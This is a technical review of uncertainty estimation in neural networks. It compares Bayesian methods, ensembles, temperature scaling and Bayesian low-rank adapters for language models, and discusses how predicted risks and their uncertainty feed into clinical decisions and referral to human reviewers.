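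The methods differed most far from the data. The neural classifiers, which used ReLU units, mostly gave probabilities near 0 or 1 with almost no uncertainty, even at distances of 700 to 1,000. The GP gave probabilities of about 0.5 with high uncertainty, as distance awareness requires. However, one class dominates far from the centre in these datasets, so the neural classifiers' extreme probabilities were often close to the truth, and the GP was less well calibrated than they were in the outer part of the test data.

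Grefsrud and colleagues use a coin-like example to show that these two aims conflict. After s positive results in N trials, a standard estimate of the probability is

(s + α) / (N + 2α)

where α sets the strength of a prior centred on one half. The estimate is unbiased only if α = 0. A single positive result then gives a probability of 1 with no uncertainty at all. With α = 1, it gives a more sensible ⅔. Caution where data are scarce thus requires some bias, which disappears as the data accumulate.

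The GP's high uncertainty far from the training data also depends on fitting the kernel well. In an extra test, Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same density, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. The GP's probabilities were correct, but as the data grew, the fitted prior variance shrank towards zero. The GP's uncertainty shrank too, even far from any training point. This happened because a flat function fit the data best, and the fitted kernel then implied that the function was flat everywhere.

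### Rankings under realistic shifts

Earlier benchmarks had found that the ranking of methods depends on the task. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers relied too much on small datasets with artificial corruptions. They used six datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as camera-trap photographs from new locations, satellite images from later years and product reviews by new customers. They dropped a seventh, an image dataset, because much of the accuracy lost on its shifted data was due to batch normalisation rather than the shift.

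To separate overconfidence from underconfidence, they used a signed ECE, which adds up the gaps between accuracy and confidence without taking absolute values. The total is the overall accuracy minus the average confidence, so it doesn't depend on the bins. It can be zero for a badly calibrated model if overconfidence on some predictions cancels underconfidence on others, but in their experiments most models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions.

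On the image-classification tasks, ensembles were much more accurate and better calibrated than single networks. Ensembles of Bayesian networks, using dropout or SWAG, improved on this only slightly. The performance of single methods varied between tasks. A last-layer Laplace approximation was the best-calibrated single method on the camera-trap photographs, but it tended to be overconfident on the other image tasks and was clearly less accurate on two of them. An early version of IVON was better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop on the camera-trap photographs, but barely improved on an ordinary network when classifying land use. On a regression task, estimating wealth from satellite images, Bayes by Backprop was among the best-calibrated single methods, but an ensemble of such networks was the worst-calibrated ensemble.

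Ensembles lost their advantage on two text tasks with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensemble members fine-tuned from the same starting weights converge to nearly the same solution. Bayes by Backprop on the last layers was the most accurate method on these tasks, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning, and it was more overconfident on the product reviews. Ensembles may still help with other language models, since in tests by Liu and colleagues an ensemble of BERT models was much better than a single one at recognising unfamiliar requests.

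Seligmann and colleagues also compared predictions with the HMC samples from Izmailov and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, single networks with dropout, SWAG or the early IVON came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did. Izmailov and colleagues had found the ensemble closer than their own variational network, so whether an ensemble or a variational network comes closer to HMC depends on the variational method.

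### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Recalibration is the alternative to a Bayesian network that needs the least computation. It uses held-out data to learn a correction to a trained network's outputs, without changing the network. *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty* (Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya, 2022) compared the two approaches on 20 small tabular datasets and one simulated one. All the networks had two hidden layers of four units. The Bayesian version used variational inference with a Gaussian that allowed some correlation between weights.

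The comparison included three corrections. Logistic calibration fits a scale and an offset, so it is close to temperature scaling. Beta calibration fits a more flexible curve, and isotonic calibration fits any curve that never decreases. The table gives each method's average rank by log loss, where 1 is best. The second column leaves out three datasets on which the ordinary network had the same log loss as a model that predicts the overall class frequency for every example.

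| Method | Average rank, all 21 datasets | Average rank, 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Beta calibration | 2.67 | 2.44 |
| No correction | 2.76 | 2.89 |
| Logistic calibration | 3.19 | 3.11 |
| Isotonic calibration | 4.29 | 4.28 |

The Bayesian network ranks first in both columns, but its lead over beta calibration almost disappears when the three datasets are excluded. On those three, the ordinary network had learned nothing that a correction could use, so the Bayesian network's large advantage came from training successfully, not from better calibration. Borgohain and colleagues found a clear difference only between the Bayesian network and isotonic calibration.

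Recalibration can also make predictions worse when there is little held-out data. On a breast-cancer dataset with 194 patients, isotonic calibration raised the log loss from 0.58 to 1.78. A Bayesian neural network needs no separate calibration set, which is an advantage on small datasets.

Retraining only the classifier is a third option. In *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, Jordahn and Olmos (2024) first train a Wide ResNet or Vision Transformer in the usual way. They then freeze the feature extractor, reset the classification layers to random values and retrain them on the same data. This improved calibration on several image datasets with little extra training and without reducing accuracy. Calibration improved further when they put a Gaussian prior on the outputs of the last hidden layer and trained the classification layers variationally.

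Jordahn and Olmos conclude that training the features and the classifier together can itself cause miscalibration. Ober and colleagues found similar evidence in their deep-kernel experiments, where a GP on frozen features had a better log loss than one trained jointly with the network in large batches.

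## Can these methods be used on large language models?

A Gaussian that models every correlation between the weights of a 7-billion-weight language model would need a covariance matrix with 49 billion billion entries. Treating the weights as independent avoids this matrix, but predicting from ten draws of the weights still takes ten passes through the model. Written answers are harder still, because the model needs a pass for every token and can word the same answer in many ways. Shen and colleagues trained language models of up to 773 million weights variationally from scratch. For larger models, most researchers start from a pretrained model and treat only the weights of a small fine-tuning adapter as random.

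Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that fine-tuning is also where Bayesian methods have the most to offer, because it may use only a few hundred examples and tends to undo the pretrained model's good calibration.

### A posterior over the adapter

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. Fine-tuning changes only B and A. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, W₀ has 16.8 million fixed weights, while B and A together have 65,536 trainable ones.

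Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. They used only the logits of the possible answer tokens (A, B, C or D, for example), which turns the language model into an ordinary classifier. After standard fine-tuning, their method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Laplace approximation to the roughly 6 million adapter weights. It stores the curvature for each thin matrix as a product of two factors, one 8 × 8 and the other 4,096 × 4,096. Because the larger factor is the size of the pretrained matrix, the method keeps only a low-rank version of that factor. It predicts with the linearised network, which gives a Gaussian over the answer logits.

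The WinoGrande-S task is to choose which of two names fills a blank in a sentence, and it has 640 training questions. The ordinary adapter had an accuracy of 67.4%, an ECE of 0.312 and a log loss of 3.15. Its confident mistakes made its log loss much worse than the 0.69 it would have had by always giving each name a probability of one half. Laplace-LoRA had nearly the same accuracy (67.3%), but an ECE of 0.021 and a log loss of 0.60. On BoolQ, a much larger set of yes-or-no questions, the two methods had nearly the same log loss (0.35 and 0.34).

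Temperature scaling achieved most of this gain. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to fit it, the log loss on WinoGrande-S fell from 2.75 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA had the lower log loss on all six tasks, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. Its practical advantage is that it needs no held-out data, because it can choose its prior variance by the marginal likelihood.

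With that choice of prior, the method worked poorly when applied only to the output layer's adapter. On the medium-sized WinoGrande set, this last-layer version had an ECE of 0.226, compared with 0.230 for the ordinary adapter and 0.074 for the full method. When the prior variance was chosen using held-out data, the ECE was 0.038 for the last-layer version and 0.048 for the full method. The last-layer version's poor calibration therefore seems to have come more from the prior variance than from leaving out the other layers.

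Neither version made the model reliable on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, the model answered about 37% of law questions correctly. Laplace-LoRA cut the ECE on the law questions from 0.352 to 0.247, but the model was still badly overconfident.

### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learn the variances along with the means by adapting Bayes by Backprop. BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation) makes only A random:

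W = W₀ + B(M + Ω ∘ ε)

where M holds the means of A, Ω its standard deviations and ε fresh standard Gaussian noise, multiplied entry by entry. LoRA starts B at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model. If B were random too, every draw would disturb that model from the first step. Although the entries of A are independent, those of W are not, because all the weights in one column of BA depend on the same eight random numbers.

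Plain Bayes by Backprop on A trained badly, with an accuracy of 56.5% on WinoGrande-S. To speed up training, BLoB computes each standard deviation as the square of a free parameter and randomly flips the signs of the noise for each example, so that the examples in a batch don't all share one draw. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, BLoB with ten draws matched the ordinary adapter's accuracy of about 86% and cut the ECE from 0.131 to 0.036 and the log loss from 1.17 to 0.40.

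In the same test, Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 0.333. Yang and colleagues reported 0.054 for the same method, model and dataset, so its performance must depend heavily on the training settings.

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, replaced the usual AdamW optimiser with IVON, which gives every weight in both A and B its own variance. After training, they set the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances to zero. IVON added 1.5 milliseconds to a training step of 167. These are averages over six question sets for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights:

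| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON, ten draws | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate and BLoB the best calibrated. Averaging over draws lowered BLoB's accuracy by almost two points but barely lowered IVON's. BLoB's mean weights, which need a single pass, had the same log loss as ten draws from IVON. Cong and colleagues didn't test temperature scaling, which would have kept IVON's accuracy and might have closed much of its calibration gap with BLoB.

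### Cheaper and newer adapters

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, TFB, that starts from a trained adapter. TFB adds noise to the adapter's matrix A and searches for the largest noise level σ that changes the log loss on a chosen dataset by no more than about 0.3%. It uses the same σ for every layer, but within each layer it divides σ by the singular values of the matrix B, which measure how strongly B stretches each direction. If σ is 0.01 and B stretches two directions by factors of 2 and 0.5, the noise in A has standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.02, and both become 0.01 after multiplication by B.

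Shi and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference. The search's result still depends on the tolerance the user chooses. They note that an overfitted adapter usually allows a larger tolerance when the search runs on the adapter's training data, so 0.3% is not a special value.

ScalaBL (2025) further reduces the number of random weights. It places a random vector s between the two matrices, giving W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, so a rank-8 adapter has only eight random numbers per weight matrix. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also works at the level of ranks, treating BA as a sum of rank-one pieces and switching pieces off at random, much as dropout does with units. It reports excellent calibration with no loss of accuracy.

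The largest models in this line of work have 30 billion weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) represents the adapter's uncertainty with a method based on inducing-point Gaussian processes, which becomes ordinary LoRA as that uncertainty shrinks to zero. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and needs about 1.2 times as much computation for training. On models with 7 to 30 billion weights, it lowered the ECE by up to 84% and the log loss by up to 76%.

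### How much do they add to temperature scaling?

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared eight of these options on the Qwen3 family, with ten draws for every method that samples. Some of them had developed ScalaBL. The table shows results on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, for three model sizes:

| Method | ECE, 0.6B | Log loss, 0.6B | ECE, 8B | Log loss, 8B | ECE, 14B | Log loss, 14B |
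|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.363 | 3.96 | 0.079 | 0.83 | 0.057 | 0.54 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 1.06 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.019 | 0.22 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.245 | 2.53 | 0.065 | 0.64 | 0.049 | 0.33 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.057 | 1.03 | 0.429 | 0.85 | 0.457 | 0.85 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.26 | 0.034 | 0.26 |
| ScalaBL | 0.122 | 1.02 | 0.036 | 0.26 | 0.039 | 0.27 |
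| TFB | 0.224 | 2.03 | 0.065 | 0.58 | 0.045 | 0.37 |

BLoB did better than temperature scaling on the smallest model, about the same on the model with 8 billion weights, and worse on the one with 14 billion. Temperature scaling cut the smallest model's ECE by 77% and its log loss by 73%, close to the best reductions that Lin and colleagues report. Large percentage reductions are therefore easy to get when starting from an overconfident adapter.

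Laplace-LoRA failed on the larger models because it made them underconfident. The 14-billion-weight model was right 90% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.10 of its ECE of 0.457.

Samplawski and colleagues point out that ARC-Challenge is a weak test of fine-tuning because the pretrained model already answered 91.2% of the questions correctly, and fine-tuning raised this only to 91.8%. They write that in such cases a Bayesian adapter is mostly a resource-intensive way to calibrate the pretrained model's existing predictions. Fine-tuning can also make a model's probabilities worse while barely improving its accuracy. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 51.3%, but log loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76.

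WinoGrande leaves more to learn, and its training sets come in several sizes. With 4 billion weights, Qwen3 had these log losses:

| Method | 160 questions | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 3.433 | 2.789 | 1.243 | 0.465 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.679 | 0.647 | 0.608 | 0.475 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.860 | 1.806 | 0.838 | 0.436 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.653 | 0.615 | 0.515 | 0.430 |
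| BLoB | 0.718 | 0.591 | 0.482 | 0.442 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters help most when training data are scarce. That is true compared with an ordinary adapter, but BLoB was slightly worse than temperature scaling with 160 questions and clearly better with 2,558. Temperature scaling may have been at an unusual disadvantage, because the held-out questions used to fit it probably differ from the test questions. It had about 30,000 of them for fitting one constant, yet it made the log loss slightly worse on the largest training set.

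A model can also have a low ECE without having learned the task. On WinoGrande-S, BLoB gave the smallest Qwen3 model an ECE of 0.016, the lowest of any method. But the model's accuracy was 50.1% and its log loss was 0.694, almost exactly what it would get by assigning each of the two answers a probability of 50%. The ordinary adapter reached 57.4% accuracy.

Bayesian adapters did look useful for choosing which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues gave an 8-billion-weight vision-language model ten labelled examples of a task, matching a plotted curve to one of four formulas, and let each method choose ten more per round. The Bayesian methods chose by how much their draws disagreed:

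disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of each draw's prediction

If half the draws give an answer a probability of 0.98 and half give it 0.02, the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.098 = 0.595. If every draw gives 0.5, the disagreement is zero. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended with a lower log loss than the other methods, and ScalaBL did especially well. But Bayesian adapters also have a lower log loss on small training sets chosen without them, so better choices of examples may explain only part of the difference.

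They also added noise to medical scans and asked the same kind of model yes-or-no questions about the scans. Ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers even at the highest noise level. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

A training run took only 5 to 20 minutes, so most of the extra computation comes from the repeated passes at prediction time. These passes need no extra memory if they run one after another. Laplace-LoRA avoids repeated passes, but its memory use grows steeply with model size. The single-pass method of Wieczorek and colleagues would take about as much computation as two or three draws, if it works on language models.

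### When the answer is free text

Laplace-LoRA's linearised prediction is impractical for ordinary text generation because, as Cong and colleagues point out, it needs the gradient of every output logit with respect to every adapter weight. With 6 million adapter weights, that is 24 million numbers for four possible answers and 192 billion for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Methods that draw weights can still generate text. Cong and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 on school maths problems, drew four adapters from IVON's posterior and had each write eight solutions. The most common final number became the answer. Accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 66.9% for 32 solutions from an AdamW adapter. Using IVON's mean weights for all 32 gave 68.3%, so most of the gain came from training with IVON rather than from drawing different weights. Drawing weights helped more with 512 solutions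 from 64 adapters, where the gain in accuracy reached 3.7 points. On a code-writing task, the differences were small and went in both directions. These experiments measured the quality of the answers but did not test whether the model's uncertainty could identify the wrong ones.

### Varied answers and stated confidence

Two popular alternatives need no distribution over weights. Semantic entropy samples several answers from one model, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If six of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital and four name Sydney, however they word it, the entropy is 0.67, whereas it is zero if all ten name the same city. The other is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage.

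Shi and colleagues object that methods based on sampled answers miss the model's true uncertainty because they don't model a distribution over its weights. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on a few hundred medical notes that support two treatments equally well. Half the credible adapters might always recommend the first treatment and half the second. A single trained adapter would then always give the same recommendation, so its semantic entropy would be zero however many answers were sampled. Sampling several adapters from the posterior would reveal the disagreement between them.

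Semantic entropy can also be high when all the model's answers are correct. For example, many drugs treat high blood pressure, so a well-informed model asked repeatedly to name one may give different answers. The disagreement measure would be low if all the adapters varied their answers in the same way.

An adapter's posterior treats the pretrained weights as certain, so it can miss errors learned in pretraining. If the model learned a falsehood then and the fine-tuning data don't address it, every draw from the posterior will probably repeat it with similar confidence. Semantic entropy also misses the error if the model repeats it consistently.

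Stated confidence could in principle catch such an error, if the model has learned that it is unreliable on that subject. But the statement is itself generated text, and it need not match either the model's token probabilities or the disagreement among credible adapters. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's probabilities. Six months later, Shi and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, called its reliability controversial.

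The objection to sampled answers and stated confidence concerns what they measure, so it doesn't show which method best predicts a wrong answer. Samplawski and colleagues acknowledge that both alternatives are often effective, but their benchmark includes neither. Both methods also work on a model that users can access only through a developer's API, whereas drawing new adapter weights requires access to the model itself.

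## How is the uncertainty reported, and what can a reader do with it?

A Bayesian classifier produces many probabilities for each input, one for every network drawn from its posterior, and software has to reduce them to something a person can read. Suppose ten sampled networks give a patient risks of 0.12, 0.16, 0.20 and so on up to 0.48. A doctor might see any of these:

| Output | For this patient | Meaning |
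|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.30 | The model's best single estimate of the risk |
| Standard deviation or interval | 0.12, or a range of 0.12 to 0.48 | How much the sampled networks disagree |
| Entropy | 0.88 bits | How unpredictable the outcome is, for whatever reason |
| Mutual information | 0.05 bits | The part of the entropy due to disagreement between networks |
| Band around a calibration curve | 0.26 to 0.39, say | The plausible event rate among all patients with an estimate near 0.30, given the size of the test set |
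| Instruction | "Refer to a specialist" | A score has crossed a threshold |

The ranges 0.12 to 0.48 and 0.26 to 0.39 measure different kinds of uncertainty, though both look like error bars around 0.30. The first shows how much the networks disagree, and the second shows how precisely the test set estimates the event rate. A larger test set would narrow the second range but leave the first unchanged.

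### Splitting the entropy

For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when p is one half. The standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is

total = H(average of the sampled probabilities)
aleatoric = average of H over the sampled probabilities
epistemic = total − aleatoric

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It measures how much less uncertain the outcome would be, on average, if we knew which sampled network was right. Samplawski and colleagues used the same quantity to choose training examples, but measured it in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats).

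| Sampled probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean probability is 0.5 in every row, so the total entropy is also the same. In the middle row, risks of 0.3 and 0.7 would often lead to different treatments, yet only 12% of the entropy counts as epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same problem with many classes, where networks can give clearly different but spread-out probabilities and still have low mutual information. One alternative is to average the KL divergence between every pair of networks. This measure is more sensitive to disagreement, but it can become very large if a single network gives some class a probability near zero.

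The epistemic and aleatoric shares also depend on the formula used to split the uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of the outcome instead of its entropy. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of p. For 0.1 and 0.9, these are 0.09 and 0.16, so the epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% using entropy. One reason the paper gives for this split is that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally credible, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, about half its value for 0.1 and 0.9. But the variance of p is also lower for complete ignorance (0.08) than for 0.1 and 0.9 (0.16).

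The split also depends on the modeller's choices, as Gillis and Trappenberg stress, and the two parts tend to be correlated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, and another study in which no current method fully separated them. The second number may therefore give a user little information beyond the first.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the mutual-information formula can count uncertainty as epistemic even when more data from the same population would never reduce it. For example, suppose all the training patients come from group A, whose outcomes are coin tosses. In group B, a single hidden fact determines every patient's outcome, and both outcomes are equally likely. The mutual information for a group B patient is one bit, and adding group A patients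 to the training set would never reduce it, whereas adding one group B patient would remove it.

If one new patient in 1,000 belongs to group B, it takes about 1,000 new patients on average to find one. So a high epistemic score isn't by itself a reason for a hospital to collect more of the same data. Young also proved that, under some forms of training, the members of an ensemble all converge on the same prediction while the true epistemic uncertainty stays above zero.

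### The number of samples and the scale

The estimate of epistemic uncertainty also depends on how many networks the program samples. If half the posterior gives a probability of 0.1 and half gives 0.9, the true mutual information is 0.53 bits. With two draws, both come from the same half 50% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.27 bits, half the true value.

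*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) showed that small samples of networks also make some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty impossible. Suppose five networks give an event an average probability of 0.02. They disagree most if four give exactly 0 and the fifth gives 0.1. The total uncertainty is then 0.141 bits, of which at most 0.048 can be epistemic. With 50 networks, one could give a probability of 1 and the rest 0, and all 0.141 bits would be epistemic. For N networks, this limit matters only when the aleatoric part is at most 1/N bits, which is the range that contains confident predictions.

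This limit helps explain why large networks often appear to have little epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers of four sizes, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest. Sampling more networks raised the share, but they say the limit is only one cause of the decline. Still, if two hospitals used the same model, one with 5 samples and the other with 50, they would report different epistemic scores for the same patient.

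Uncertainty can also be reported as the spread in either probabilities or logits. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares an ensemble of 500 networks, a variational Bayesian network and SNGP, which has a Gaussian-process output layer, at predicting which of 7,664 men with prostate cancer would die of it within 13 years. All three had an ECE of 0.011 and nearly the same ability to rank patients by risk. But when Blattmann and colleagues sorted patients by the variance of the logit, SNGP's log loss was worse for patients with higher variance, while the other two models' log loss was better for such patients.

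Their explanation is that for the ensemble and the variational network, the variance of the logit is roughly proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is largest for extreme probabilities. With a constant of 0.01, the logit standard deviation is 0.20 for a patient with a risk of 0.5 and 0.46 for a patient with a risk of 0.05. On the probability scale the order reverses, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02. This matches the pattern Grefsrud and colleagues found on synthetic data, and it means that the standard deviation adds little information to the mean on either scale.

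The ranking on patient data is reversed partly because only 7% of the men died of prostate cancer. Most extreme predictions are therefore low risks that turn out to be right, and these have a low log loss. A second test, on artificial data, is more convincing because Blattmann and colleagues made the amount of data independent of the class probabilities. SNGP's variance closely followed how sparse the data were, while the other two mainly followed the randomness of the labels.

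### When does the spread change a decision?

Suppose an event causes a loss of 1, and treatment always prevents it but causes a loss of 0.25. Without treatment, the expected loss equals the risk of the event, so treatment is better whenever the risk is above 0.25.

Suppose one patient's risk is known to be 0.30 and another's is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50. Leaving the second patient untreated has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30, the same as for the first. Treatment has a loss of 0.25 in both cases, so the doctor should treat both. The spread doesn't affect the decision because the loss without treatment is proportional to the risk, so its expected value depends only on the mean risk.

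The disagreement about the second patient's risk matters if the doctor can find out more before choosing. If a test revealed that risk, the doctor would not treat at 0.10 and would treat at 0.50. The expected loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.175, so the test is worth doing if it adds a loss of less than 0.075. The same test would not help the first patient, because there is no disagreement to resolve. A test that revealed the outcome itself would cut both patients' expected loss to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, but that requires new information about the patient and not just a better model.

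A wide interval does not affect a decision if it lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 0.1. An interval of 0.3 to 0.95 may be acceptable because every value in it leads to the same decision, whereas the narrower interval of 0.05 to 0.3 may not be, because it crosses the threshold.

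Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest calculating how much of the distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If 60% is below and 40% above, the doctor might look for more information. This split is easy to explain, but it ignores how much harm a wrong choice would do. With the threshold at 0.25, a patient whose risk is equally likely to be 0.24 or 0.36 has the same 50–50 split as the patient with 0.10 or 0.50. Learning the true risk would reduce the expected loss by only 0.005 for the first patient, compared with 0.075 for the second. For the patient with ten sampled risks, four are below 0.25, and the reduction would be 0.028.

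Allowing for uncertainty can also move the estimated risk across a decision threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives 0.051, but the mean of his uncertainty distribution is 0.047, so the better choice becomes no biopsy. The choice matters little this close to the threshold. If a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1 and a biopsy as a loss of 0.05, the expected losses of the two choices differ by 0.003.

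The direction of the change is also surprising, because averaging over a Gaussian logit centred on the fitted value would have moved a low risk up towards one half. Riley and colleagues used bootstrapping, which refits the model to random resamples of the training data, and the median of the resulting risks was only 0.043. The distribution was therefore not centred on the fitted risk, and in a case this close, the answer depends on how the distribution was built.

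### What an interval covers

Riley and colleagues recommend quantifying the uncertainty of every clinical prediction model's estimates. To show why, they trained two models to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one on 40,830 patients and the other on 500. The model trained on 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 0.24, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. Without the interval, that estimate would have looked as trustworthy as one from the model trained on 40,830. Intervals can also show that a model is less reliable for some groups than for others. In a study that Riley and colleagues cite, a Bayesian model's predictions of emergency care after chemotherapy were more uncertain for Black patients than for others.

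These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of training data. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much estimated risks also vary with modelling choices and the source of the data. They estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant for 100 patients, using every combination of 33 modelling methods, 6 ways of handling the measurements and training data from 3 hospitals. They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, which produced 59,400 models. "Range" below is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's estimated risks, averaged over patients. "Minority" is the share of models whose estimate for a patient fell on the less common side of the threshold for surgery, a risk of 0.1, averaged over patients.

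| What varied | Range, 400 training patients | Range, 10,000 | Minority, 400 | Minority, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 0.22 | 0.04 | 6% | 1% |
| Sample, method, measurements and hospital | not given here | 0.39 | 12% | 11% |

More data almost eliminated the disagreement caused by sampling but barely affected the rest. Even so, the models performed well on average, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. The posterior of a Bayesian neural network normally covers only the kind of uncertainty in the first row, because it assumes one architecture, one prior and one source of data. Barreñada and colleagues gave every combination equal weight, including any that a careful analyst would have rejected, so the 0.39 isn't a posterior interval.

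A band around a calibration curve can show the uncertainty in how often an outcome occurs among everyone with the same estimated risk, however different they are otherwise. It becomes wider with fewer test patients. Riley and colleagues show such a band from a test of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients with an estimated risk of 0.8, the band runs from 0.78 to 1.00, so between about 78 and 100 of every 100 such patients would have a recurrence. At an estimate of 0.2, it runs from about 0.25 to 0.45, which suggests that the model understates the risk there. The bands in the health-record study by Li and colleagues look similar but show the spread across sampled networks.

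A "±" after an accuracy can be misleading because it may leave out the uncertainty from a limited test set. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model judged prostate outlines with an accuracy of 90.5% ± 0.7. The 0.7 is the standard deviation across 30 dropout passes over the same test images. With 602 images, the standard error from the limited test set would be about 1.2 points if every image were independent. It is probably larger because the images come from only 31 patients.

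### Referring a case to a person

A referral rule sends a model's uncertain predictions to a human reviewer. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, describe four possible results, since a prediction may be right or wrong and the model may be certain or uncertain about it. A wrong but certain prediction is dangerous because nobody checks it, while a right but uncertain one only wastes the reviewer's time. They stress that ordinary Bayesian training does not guarantee high uncertainty on wrong predictions.

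One existing score is the share of cases that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and the referral rule refers 6 of the errors and 10 correct predictions as uncertain. The score is (80 + 6)/100 = 0.86. Referring no cases would score 0.90, although all 10 errors would go unchecked. The score gives equal weight to a missed error and an unnecessary referral, so it's a poor basis for choosing a threshold in medicine.

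In radiotherapy that adapts to the patient's anatomy on the day, clinicians have to check the outlines of the tumour and nearby organs while the patient lies on the treatment table. Yan and colleagues' model labels each outline "acceptable" or "revision required". It uses dropout at a rate of 0.1 in its final layers, averages 30 passes and takes about 13 milliseconds per image. If the entropy of the averaged prediction is above a threshold, a clinician checks the outline whatever its label. Yan and colleagues used 31 validation patients to set the threshold for each organ so that, among outlines below the threshold, the model would label 98% of the bad ones "revision required".

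On the test set, this rule referred 3.2% of the prostate images, and the model caught 98.6% of the bad outlines among the rest. Because missing an error is especially serious for the prostate, Yan and colleagues also tried a threshold that had produced no misses on the validation data. It referred 33.9% of the prostate test images and again missed no bad outlines. But the test set contained only 301 bad prostate outlines, so this result is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%.

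They call their score epistemic, but it is the entropy of the mean probability, which measures total uncertainty. With two classes, it depends only on how close that mean is to one half. A threshold of 0.92 bits refers cases with a mean between about 0.34 and 0.66, and the stricter threshold of 0.11 refers those between 0.015 and 0.985. Disagreement between the 30 passes affects the rule only through the mean. A single well-calibrated probability might therefore work just as well. Similarly, an ordinary network was hard to beat at selective prediction in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues.

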